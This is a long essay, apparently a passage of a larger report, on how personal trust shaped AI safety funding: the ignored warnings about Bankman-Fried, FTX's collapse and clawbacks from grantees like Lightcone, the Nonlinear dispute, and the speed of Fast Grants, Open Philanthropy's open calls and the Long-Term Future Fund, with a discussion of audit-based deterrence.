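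Bankman-Fried's colleagues at Alameda learned by working with him that their trust was misplaced. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer at Alameda, said the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried kept the firm's own capital and its trading money in one pool. Early executives also believed he had agreed to own 40% of the company and had then registered himself as its only owner.

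In early April 2018, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room at the firm's new offices in Berkeley. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and threatened to quit if he didn't. He left without a word and refused to resign the next day. All four resigned, and about half of Alameda's 30 employees left too. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on the job, soon had to leave the country.

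### Where the warnings stopped

According to four people who knew of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. By the end of 2018, senior figures were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board, and one of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* also reported that a group in the movement had discussed his conduct that year.

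| Period | Who knew | How they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Alameda's managers and many of its staff | They worked with him | About half of the firm left |
| 2018 and 2019 | MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, according to TIME | Former Alameda staff told them | No public warning |
| Late 2018 | Other senior people in EA | Emails and conversations | A debate about his seat on CEA's board, which he left in 2019 |
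| 2022 | Most people who applied to the Future Fund | They had no public account to consult | They took the money |

The warnings from Berkeley reached the most influential people in the movement but went no further. One person told TIME that CEA had contacted them in 2019 for an internal investigation, which MacAskill helped conduct, into its dealings with Alameda. CEA did not tell the magazine why Bankman-Fried had left its board.

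When TIME published its account in March 2023, MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an ongoing independent investigation. Karnofsky did not respond. People familiar with the conversations said that leaders had treated the complaints as ordinary start-up quarrels or as one person's word against another's. Bouscal said she was with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport in late 2018 while Mac Aulay talked to MacAskill by phone, and got the impression that he believed Bankman-Fried. But Bouscal was a close friend of Mac Aulay's and was relying on Mac Aulay's side of the call.

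TIME's account rests on interviews with seven people, most of them anonymous, and on emails and the document from the April meeting. Some of the seven had lost a fight with Bankman-Fried and had reason to resent him. The document is harder to discount because it was written years before the outcome was known.

None of those who gave warnings said they had reported a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the walkout. An early Alameda employee similarly argued in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known firsthand about its improper relationship with Alameda. Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organization, later said its lawyers had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. That finding is compatible with TIME's report, since people there could have known that Bankman-Fried lied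 to his colleagues without knowing that he stole from his customers.

Whatever MacAskill concluded in 2018, he vouched for Bankman-Fried in 2022. While Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

### From the Future Fund to the verdict

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 with Beckstead in charge and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments totaling $132 million, according to Reuters figures cited in The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. By TIME's count, the fund gave EA causes more than $160 million in under nine months.

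FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the fund's whole team resigned. They told grantees that the fund probably could not honor many of the grants it had committed to.

A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. The judge sentenced him in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. By the judge's figures, customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) reported the court's finding that he had reassured customers while spending their money on property, political donations and investments, and had falsified records to hide it. He applied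 for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

### What the field lost

The Future Fund provided more than a quarter of the money that the four large funds granted to AI safety in 2022. Losing a donor that large would have hurt even if he had closed his fund honestly and given a year's notice. He gave no notice, and some grantees had already left jobs or started courses. One doctoral student told Reuters he had to drop out of his Cambridge program because the money never came. The fund doesn't appear to have published a total for its unpaid grants.

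Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it, even if they had done the work they promised and spent it on living costs. Bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some payments that a company made before it failed, so that its creditors can share them. The Deep Dive describes a period of 90 days before the filing, but that limit applies to only one type of claim. For payments that count as fraudulent transfers, the federal limit is two years, a period that includes every grant the Future Fund made.

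The estate asked recipients of FTX payments in early 2023 to return the money by the end of February. Effective Ventures eventually paid the estate $26.8 million, the same amount its American and British entities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. BERI, the existential-risk nonprofit, returned all of its FTX funds. Others waited, and for two years careful grantees had to plan for the possibility that they might have to return the money. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had until November 2024 to sue, and that grantees it had not sued by then should be safe unless they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline.

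Lightcone waited, and the FTX estate sued for about $5 million. The case began on May 13, 2024, against CFAR, two Lightcone entities and FTX's own foundation, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Lightcone was legally a project of CFAR, which had received the grants on its behalf. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* lists among the payments 14 wire transfers worth $2.9 million and a $1 million deposit for the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven. The estate called the deposit an unpaid loan. Oliver Habryka denied that any FTX money had gone into buying the property and said the company that had handled the sale still held the deposit.

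The estate also complained that CFAR had ignored it for months in 2023. Habryka said that every lawyer he consulted had advised him to wait, though he came to think this was a mistake. He said that by the time FTX collapsed, Lightcone had spent almost all of the grant money on the work FTX had wanted to support, and that it had offered the estate about $700,000, most of its remaining assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer.

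The two sides settled for $1.7 million. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that this was about half of what Lightcone had received, and that legal fees had taken another 15%. He had also spent most of his energy for a year on the dispute. Tallinn and the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance. Tallinn will withhold half of what future rounds of the fund recommend for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million.

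The man who had lent Alameda much of its first capital also helped Lightcone, one of its grantees, pay off FTX's creditors. Friends in the network could organize a rescue, and without one Lightcone might not have survived. But part of the cost fell on Lightcone's later work, and the rescue made it more dependent on a single donor.

Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million, partly because of FTX and partly because Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, had stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributed Good Ventures' decision to concern about Moskovitz's reputation. Habryka estimated very roughly that two-thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding sources were gone, and that repaying the advance would absorb another sixth.

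### Why did the warnings have so little effect?

One explanation is that the information stayed private. This accounts well for the position of ordinary grantees, but not for the decisions of people who had heard the warnings. A student applying to the Future Fund in March 2022 had no way to look up what had happened in a Berkeley conference room four years earlier, and some of the people who could have told her had left the movement.

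Bankman-Fried's friends and beneficiaries may also have been reluctant to judge him. MacAskill was an old friend, and organizations connected to MacAskill later received about $33 million from the Future Fund: $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million for CEA and $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford. Someone who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich.

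When Mac Aulay gave her first warnings, Alameda was less than a year old and FTX did not exist, so leaders could hope for large donations but had yet to receive them. Friendship and old quarrels probably mattered more than donations at that stage. A senior member of the community said that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA. They may therefore have judged the warning by how much they liked her, which is a poor way to assess an accounting claim that others had also made.

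Dependence on the community also kept people quiet. One early Alameda employee said nothing because Bankman-Fried had influence in EA, strengthened by his closeness to MacAskill, and people who hoped to work for EA organizations did not want to cross him. Someone who did speak up recalled Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over her or anyone else. Coleman's diamond merchants stayed honest because a thief would lose his whole community, but at Alameda it was the people with something to report who feared that loss.

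In Greif's account, each Maghribi merchant also saved money by shunning a cheat. An EA organization that refused Bankman-Fried's donations would have lost money, while other EA organizations could have kept accepting them.

The third explanation is that checking him was nobody's job. The Future Fund vetted its grantees but not the man whose money it gave away. CEA's board had some responsibility for him while he was a member, but after he left, no one in the movement had the authority to demand his accounts.

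Each grantee also had little reason to investigate Bankman-Fried on its own. The rule used earlier for endorsements applies to warnings too. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred founders of firms like Alameda will commit a serious fraud, and that half of those founders lose their whole management team in a dispute over honesty, compared with 5% of the others. After such a walkout, the odds of fraud rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of about 9%. A leader who had heard everything in 2018 could reasonably think that Bankman-Fried would probably never commit a serious fraud, but a 9% chance is far too high to ignore in someone who may one day supply a quarter of a field's money.

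Now suppose that an investigation would have cost $500,000 and had an even chance of exposing a fraud in time, and that grantees would otherwise lose everything they had been given. By June 2022 the average grant or investment was also about $500,000. The expected saving for the average recipient was only about $23,000, so none of them should have paid for the investigation alone. Across all $132 million, the expected saving was about $6 million, 12 times the cost, so the recipients needed someone to investigate on behalf of all of them.

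The second and third explanations together fit the record best. The people who had the information were also his friends, and no rule required them to pass it on.

### Professional investors were deceived too

The strongest defense of the movement's leaders is that people with formal procedures did no better. Investors in FTX lost $1.7 billion. Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, wrote off $275 million, although it said it had spent about eight months on due diligence and had read audited accounts that showed a profit. If a team with lawyers and accountants could not detect the fraud in that time, a philosopher who had heard concerns from a few acquaintances could hardly have been expected to.

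This defense is right about audits of records, which were unlikely to catch Bankman-Fried because he falsified his. If the investigation in the example had a 5% chance of success instead of 50%, its expected saving would fall to about $600,000, barely more than its cost. More paperwork alone would probably not have protected the Future Fund's grantees.

But the investors had procedures that the EA leaders lacked, while MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky had reportedly heard from people who had seen Bankman-Fried mislead his own investors. Personal networks are supposed to be good at supplying this kind of information, which accounts don't contain. The leaders received it through their network but did not make it available to those who needed it. An investor who had spoken to the four executives from Alameda might have asked to see how FTX kept customers' money apart from Alameda's, though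 it is impossible to know whether he would have received an honest answer.

The leaders also had simpler options than an investigation. They could have declined to vouch for him in public, advised grantees to keep a reserve, or asked him for an independent board before building so many plans on his money. None of these required proof of a crime. They would have offended him and perhaps led to a smaller Future Fund.

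Investors also expect some companies to fail, and they spread their money so that one failure won't ruin them. A grantee with a single donor can't do this. Temasek's $275 million was a tiny part of its portfolio, but a Future Fund grant could be a researcher's whole income.

### Affinity fraud

The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses the term "affinity fraud" for investment schemes that target members of a religious, ethnic, professional or similar community and exploit the trust among them. The organizer, who usually belongs to the group or pretends to, first recruits a few respected members, often without telling them the scheme is a fraud. Others join because these members vouch for it. Victims may later hesitate to call the police because they would rather settle the matter within the group.

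The Baptist Foundation of Arizona raised money from members of Southern Baptist churches, who believed their savings would earn a good return and support Baptist causes. When its property investments lost value, its managers hid the losses by selling the properties at inflated prices to companies that insiders controlled, and used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. The foundation filed for bankruptcy in 1999, owing roughly $570 million to about 11,000 people.

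The foundation's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms. A former accountant at the foundation told Andersen about her suspicions more than two years before the collapse, but the firm kept approving the accounts. Andersen later paid $217 million to settle claims. As at Alameda, someone who had worked inside noticed the problem early and told people who could have acted on it. In Arizona those people had a formal duty to check, so a duty alone doesn't guarantee that people will act on a warning either.

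The early Alameda looks much like the foundation, because its founders promised profits for a shared cause and raised their first capital from people who believed in that cause. FTX looks less like it. Most of FTX's victims were customers with no connection to effective altruism, and the movement received far more from Bankman-Fried than it lent him. The movement mainly contributed respectability to the fraud, along with staff and money at the start.

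Bankman-Fried had also been part of the movement for four years before he founded Alameda, and there is little sign that he joined it to steal. A long conversation about ethics might have exposed an impostor, but it would not have exposed a sincere believer who was willing to cheat for the cause.

### Nonlinear and the standing of an employer

Newcomers to the field have had to rely on reputation to choose employers as well as donors. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who had run the Lightcone Offices with Habryka, published a long post about Nonlinear, a small organization that ran programs to support AI safety work. He based it largely on the accounts of two people he called Alice and Chloe, who had lived and traveled with Nonlinear's founders while working with them. They described financial dependence, blurred boundaries between work and private life, and fear of retaliation if they complained.

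Nonlinear denied mistreating them. That December it published a rebuttal in which it said many of the claims were false or misleading, with an appendix of more than 200 pages that included messages and other records. It also objected that Pace had refused to wait a week for its evidence. Pace had warned readers that he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture. He paid each of his two main sources $5,000. No court has ruled on the dispute, and the two sides still disagree about much of what happened.

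They agree, however, that Chloe received about $1,000 a month in cash and that her employer covered housing, food and travel. Many people would hesitate to accept such terms from an unknown company, since quitting would mean losing a home as well as a job. The same terms can seem normal when they come from an organization with a recognized place in the AI safety community, particularly to a newcomer who knows that people in the community often live with their colleagues. She may assume that someone has checked the employer, when others have only assumed the same.

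Pace's reputation worked against Nonlinear in much the same way. Most readers could not check the evidence behind the first post, and many probably believed the post because they trusted Pace. If Nonlinear's rebuttal is right, that trust badly harmed people who had done little wrong. If Pace's sources are right instead, earlier trust in Nonlinear had left two people with nowhere to complain until a private individual spent months on their case. A written contract and an agreed contact for complaints would have helped whichever side was telling the truth.

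## Could formal procedures have been as fast?

A few funders have made quick decisions about people they had never met, but formal procedures can be slow. Contracts and complaints procedures take time to set up, and friends often do without them for that reason. According to a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. If the only alternative were waiting that long, a field would often do better to take a friend's word.

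### Fast Grants

Fast Grants paid for research on COVID-19. Fortune (2023) traces it to a five-minute call early in the pandemic between Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new disease. Collison and Cowen opened applications about ten days after having the idea. The form took less than half an hour to fill in, and they promised a decision within 48 hours and the money a few days later.

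The program's organizers expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in the first week. The first grants still went out within 48 hours. Later rounds, which often required a closer look at earlier results, took up to two weeks. In 2020, the program raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants. It funded about 4% of more than 6,000 applications, the same share as the Future Fund's open call.

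Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing, or between four and eight minutes per application. Each successful application had at least three readers, but one or two enthusiastic ones were enough to get it funded, much as in the S-process. In their article for a16z, the organizers admitted that they had not tried to "optimize for perfection or fairness", and doubted that more time would have changed many of their decisions. But InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, reports that several scientists doubted such hasty review could lead to well-constructed studies.

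In a survey of recipients, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. One recipient, a Yale team that had failed to get timely money from its own School of Public Health, showed that saliva tests for COVID-19 could work as well as nasal swabs. But people who have just received a grant have reason to praise it, and the organizers thought most recipients might have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that the grants had sped up some important work by about six months. It would be a stronger test to follow the applicants who narrowly missed out and see how many did the work anyway.

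Quick funding also didn't always lead to quick research. Fast Grants funded several American drug trials, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them.

### Strangers with credentials

Fast Grants needed personal trust to raise its money. Several donors gave a million dollars or more without speaking to the organizers. *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021) lists Collison's brother John among the donors, along with Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Paul Graham. The organizers noticed that individuals were much more willing than institutions to back an unproven project based on trust in the people running it. Cowen already had a grant program, Emergent Ventures, whose systems Fast Grants could reuse. Two unknown people with the same form would probably have taken much longer than ten days to get started.

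Applicants didn't need personal connections, but they had to be scientists who ran their own labs or research programs and were already working on COVID-19. A university or institute had therefore already vetted most of them, and would notice if one of them misused the money. A large share of the grants went to the top twenty universities, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, although reviewers did not formally score an applicant's institution. The organizers had expected to find good work mainly outside the most prestigious universities.

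Fast Grants relied on credentials, which other institutions had spent years checking, instead of friendship. A promising applicant in AI safety in 2014 might have had some LessWrong posts and no employer, which would have given a reviewer with eight minutes much less evidence to judge.

### Open calls in AI safety

By 2025 more people in AI safety had a track record that a stranger could judge. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited anyone to apply for a share of roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent 300 words, and the foundation expected to reply within two weeks. It aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal, and paid only after legal checks. Someone who took two weeks to write the full proposal could expect a decision about three months after sending the 300 words.

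The call also reached people outside the usual circles. An engineering mailing list at Auburn University in Alabama carried Open Philanthropy's invitation, for example.

The foundation, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The money went to more than 200 grants, some made outside the call, but Alexander Berger, the chief executive, credited the call with helping to more than triple spending. The team had changed its approval process to move faster, and other teams were considering something similar. Berger did not report how long applicants had waited, so the letter does not show whether the foundation met its targets of two weeks and two months.

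A second open call, for work on AI governance, had similar aims. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form and promised most applicants a reply within a week. A full proposal would take two to six hours, and the foundation aimed to say within another three weeks whether it would investigate further.

Governments can run open calls too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. A regrantor who relied on acquaintances would have had trouble reaching that many institutions.

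### The Long-Term Future Fund falls behind

The Long-Term Future Fund was closer to the old network. A few managers, most of whom had jobs in AI safety, used their spare time to give small grants to individuals and new projects. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, described in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* how it fell behind. She replaced its three application rounds a year with a form that anyone could submit at any time. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023.

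From January 2022 to April 2023, half the applicants heard back within 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. Bergal apologized for being unreliable and changed the form to warn that the fund might miss an applicant's deadline.

Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. If five managers had each worked six hours a week, they would have had more than seven hours for each application in 2020, but less than two by 2023. Even two hours is many times what Fast Grants spent. But the Fast Grants reviewers read applications in a burst, while a fund manager with a demanding job might not open one for weeks. Several managers also left to concentrate on their other work. New managers needed more of Bergal's time, so decisions increasingly had to wait for her. The collapse of FTX then brought more applications,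 made each decision harder, and kept at least one manager overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath.

Trust between the managers and their contacts could not make up for a lack of time. Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, was not necessarily faster. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a fund manager predicted that most of the fund's grantees would either wait many months for an answer from Open Philanthropy or quickly hear that it had no time to evaluate them. Open Philanthropy had close ties to the network in both 2023 and 2025, so ties alone can't explain why it moved faster in 2025.

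| Program | First step | Time to a decision | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, first round | Form of under 30 minutes | 48 hours | The organizers' account |
| Fast Grants, later rounds | Form of under 30 minutes | Up to two weeks | The organizers' account |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to 2023 | Open form | Median of 29 days | The chair's figures |
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | 300 words | Two weeks for a first reply, then two months from the full proposal | Targets |
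| NIH | Long application | 200 to 600 days | NIH's figure, quoted by Fast Grants' organizers |

In the first round of Fast Grants, the whole assessment took 48 hours, slightly less than even the Future Fund's usual 72 hours for a regrant. Speed seems to have depended mostly on having enough reviewers available at once, a short form and few people who could say no.

### Trust with a camera in the corridor

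Quick decisions about strangers are safe only if cheating is hard or unprofitable. Manheim (2022), in *EA is a global community—but should it be?*, distinguished two kinds of high trust. Under naive trust, people simply assume that others share their values. Sophisticated trust relies on arrangements that make cheating difficult and leave cheaters worse off. He wrote soon after FTX collapsed and thought effective altruism had relied only on naive trust.

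Manheim's example was his graduate school at RAND, an American research institute, where he used to leave his wallet on his desk when he went to meetings. After someone stole something from a student's desk, everyone received an email saying that security could review the camera footage and would expel the thief. Manheim had never thought about the cameras, but they were part of the reason he could leave his wallet out. The institute also checked the time sheets that determined people's pay. It questioned one student who had billed two 16-hour days in a week, and who turned out to have worked them.

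Neither check slowed anyone down beforehand. The student worked his long days first and answered questions later. Due diligence on a grant delays everyone, including honest applicants, but an audit after payment delays nobody. It deters a cheat if

q × F > (1 − q) × G

Here q is the chance of an audit that would catch the cheat, G is what he could steal, and F is what he would lose if caught, besides the stolen money. In an invented example, a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000 and audits 10 of them at $5,000 each. The audits cost $50,000, or 1% of the money granted, but a cheat has only a 10% chance of being caught, so the threat works only on people with more than $450,000 to lose. Auditing 25 grants raises the cost to $125,000 and lowers the threshold to $150,000. A researcher who hopes for several more years of grants may well have that much to lose. Audits are less useful against incompetence,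 because a bad manager doesn't expect to fail.

Manheim saw only two ways forward for effective altruism. It could build the institutions that sophisticated trust requires, perhaps by giving members or organizations formal credentials, or it could stop trying to be a single global community. He preferred the second and argued that a community that trusts by default has to stay small. One reader objected that breaking up the community would leave people like Alameda's former staff with nobody to warn, and wanted more trust instead, with clear ethical rules and expulsion for breaking them. Manheim replied that people had kept their concerns quiet because they feared the community's disapproval. He didn't think the community could have stopped Bankman-Fried, but thought it could have avoided automatically trusting a man most members had never heard of.

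The two positions are closer than they sound, because expulsion is a form of F in the formula and works only if somebody is likely to discover the misconduct. Somebody did discover it at Alameda, so a camera would have added little.

### New checks and their cost in time

EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, left Effective Ventures and merged with CEA in July 2025. Fund managers still chose the grants, but according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, CEA would review them for due diligence and legal compliance, much as Effective Ventures had. The move caused a delay. A forum notice, *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*, gave applicants a deadline of May 9, and EA Funds would not process later requests until at least August 1, twelve weeks after the deadline. Because this delay came from a one-time reorganization, it is weak evidence of how long a normal review takes.

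The review also had a lasting effect on which grants were considered. When the fund's managers decided to close it in 2026, Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the grants he was most excited about had been legally complicated or risky for CEA's reputation, including grants to individuals, to companies and to projects close to political advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only what CEA could easily handle. He gave no figures and thought CEA had made a reasonable choice. His account suggests that the review may have done the most harm by keeping people from proposing some grants at all, which wouldn't appear in any record of response times.

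Public reporting lets donors and critics see where money went, but it takes staff time. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports because the fund was overwhelmed with applications, and she had let some grants stay private. She thought both decisions led to more good grants, but donors could see less of what their money did. The fund's successor has reversed this policy. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quarterly reports and a full-time team, with private grants included only in the totals. The new fund declined to name a target for response times until it could meet one, and said it would publish its first report by the end of 2026.

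Giving What We Can evaluates how funds choose their grants. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it explained that it could not rely on its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund when deciding whether to trust the new fund, because the team and scope had changed. This is sensible, since a reputation for good judgment belongs to the people who earned it, but it means a new fund has to start without an outside endorsement.

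All of these procedures vet grantees or the people who choose them, and none vets the donor, although a donor's fraud did the most damage in 2022. Organizations may vet large donors privately, but a grantee can't rely on vetting she doesn't know about.

### Which decisions still depend on knowing people?

Small grants with clear outputs are the easiest to formalize. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected to speed up some grants for expenses such as access to AI models. For small grants, a proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. The possible loss is limited, the money buys something definite, and the funder can look at the result, so knowing the applicant personally adds little. But an open call takes time to set up, and in 2015 a donor could have telephoned all thirty or so researchers in less time than it takes to design a form.

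New organizations are harder to fund through formal applications, partly because an application form is of little use when nobody has yet thought of applying. The same call required more due diligence for new organizations and set a higher bar, and the AI governance call generally excluded those with broad aims. Coefficient Giving closed the governance call in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. Berger wrote that helping to create a new grantee takes far more work per dollar at first and sometimes means recruiting the founder.

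One of his examples was MATS, the mentoring program formerly called SERI MATS. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now runs several groups of about 100 people a year. Berger mentioned it because it had not looked especially promising, so a scoring system based on past achievements might have rejected it. But he did not say whether anyone at the foundation knew the students, and he was choosing from grants that had succeeded. (His wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, as he disclosed in a footnote. In a small field, formal procedures don't make personal ties disappear.)

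Ideas that are hard to explain also do badly on short forms. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its technical call and admitted that they leaned toward subjects its evaluators already knew. It set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to controlling AI far more capable than people. Most of what the founders of AI safety were doing in 2005 would have belonged in one of those two categories.

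Parikh thought full-time grantmakers rarely understand a subject deeply enough to back an overlooked or "low status" idea, and preferred the judgment of people who do the work. This is a good reason to use expert evaluators, but not to rely on friends, since experts can judge strangers' proposals too. But experts in a small field mostly know each other. Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Oliver Habryka runs using the S-process. One reader of Parikh's post expected many recipients to be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them, and thought this was acceptable if everyone recognized it.

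Choosing a co-founder is probably the hardest decision to formalize. References and work tests can show whether someone is competent, but not how they behave when money is running out and their co-founder disagrees with them. A formal program can still help people find this out sooner. The Transformative AI Fund says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project goes ahead. Two strangers could use such a grant to work together for a few months before either gives up a career.
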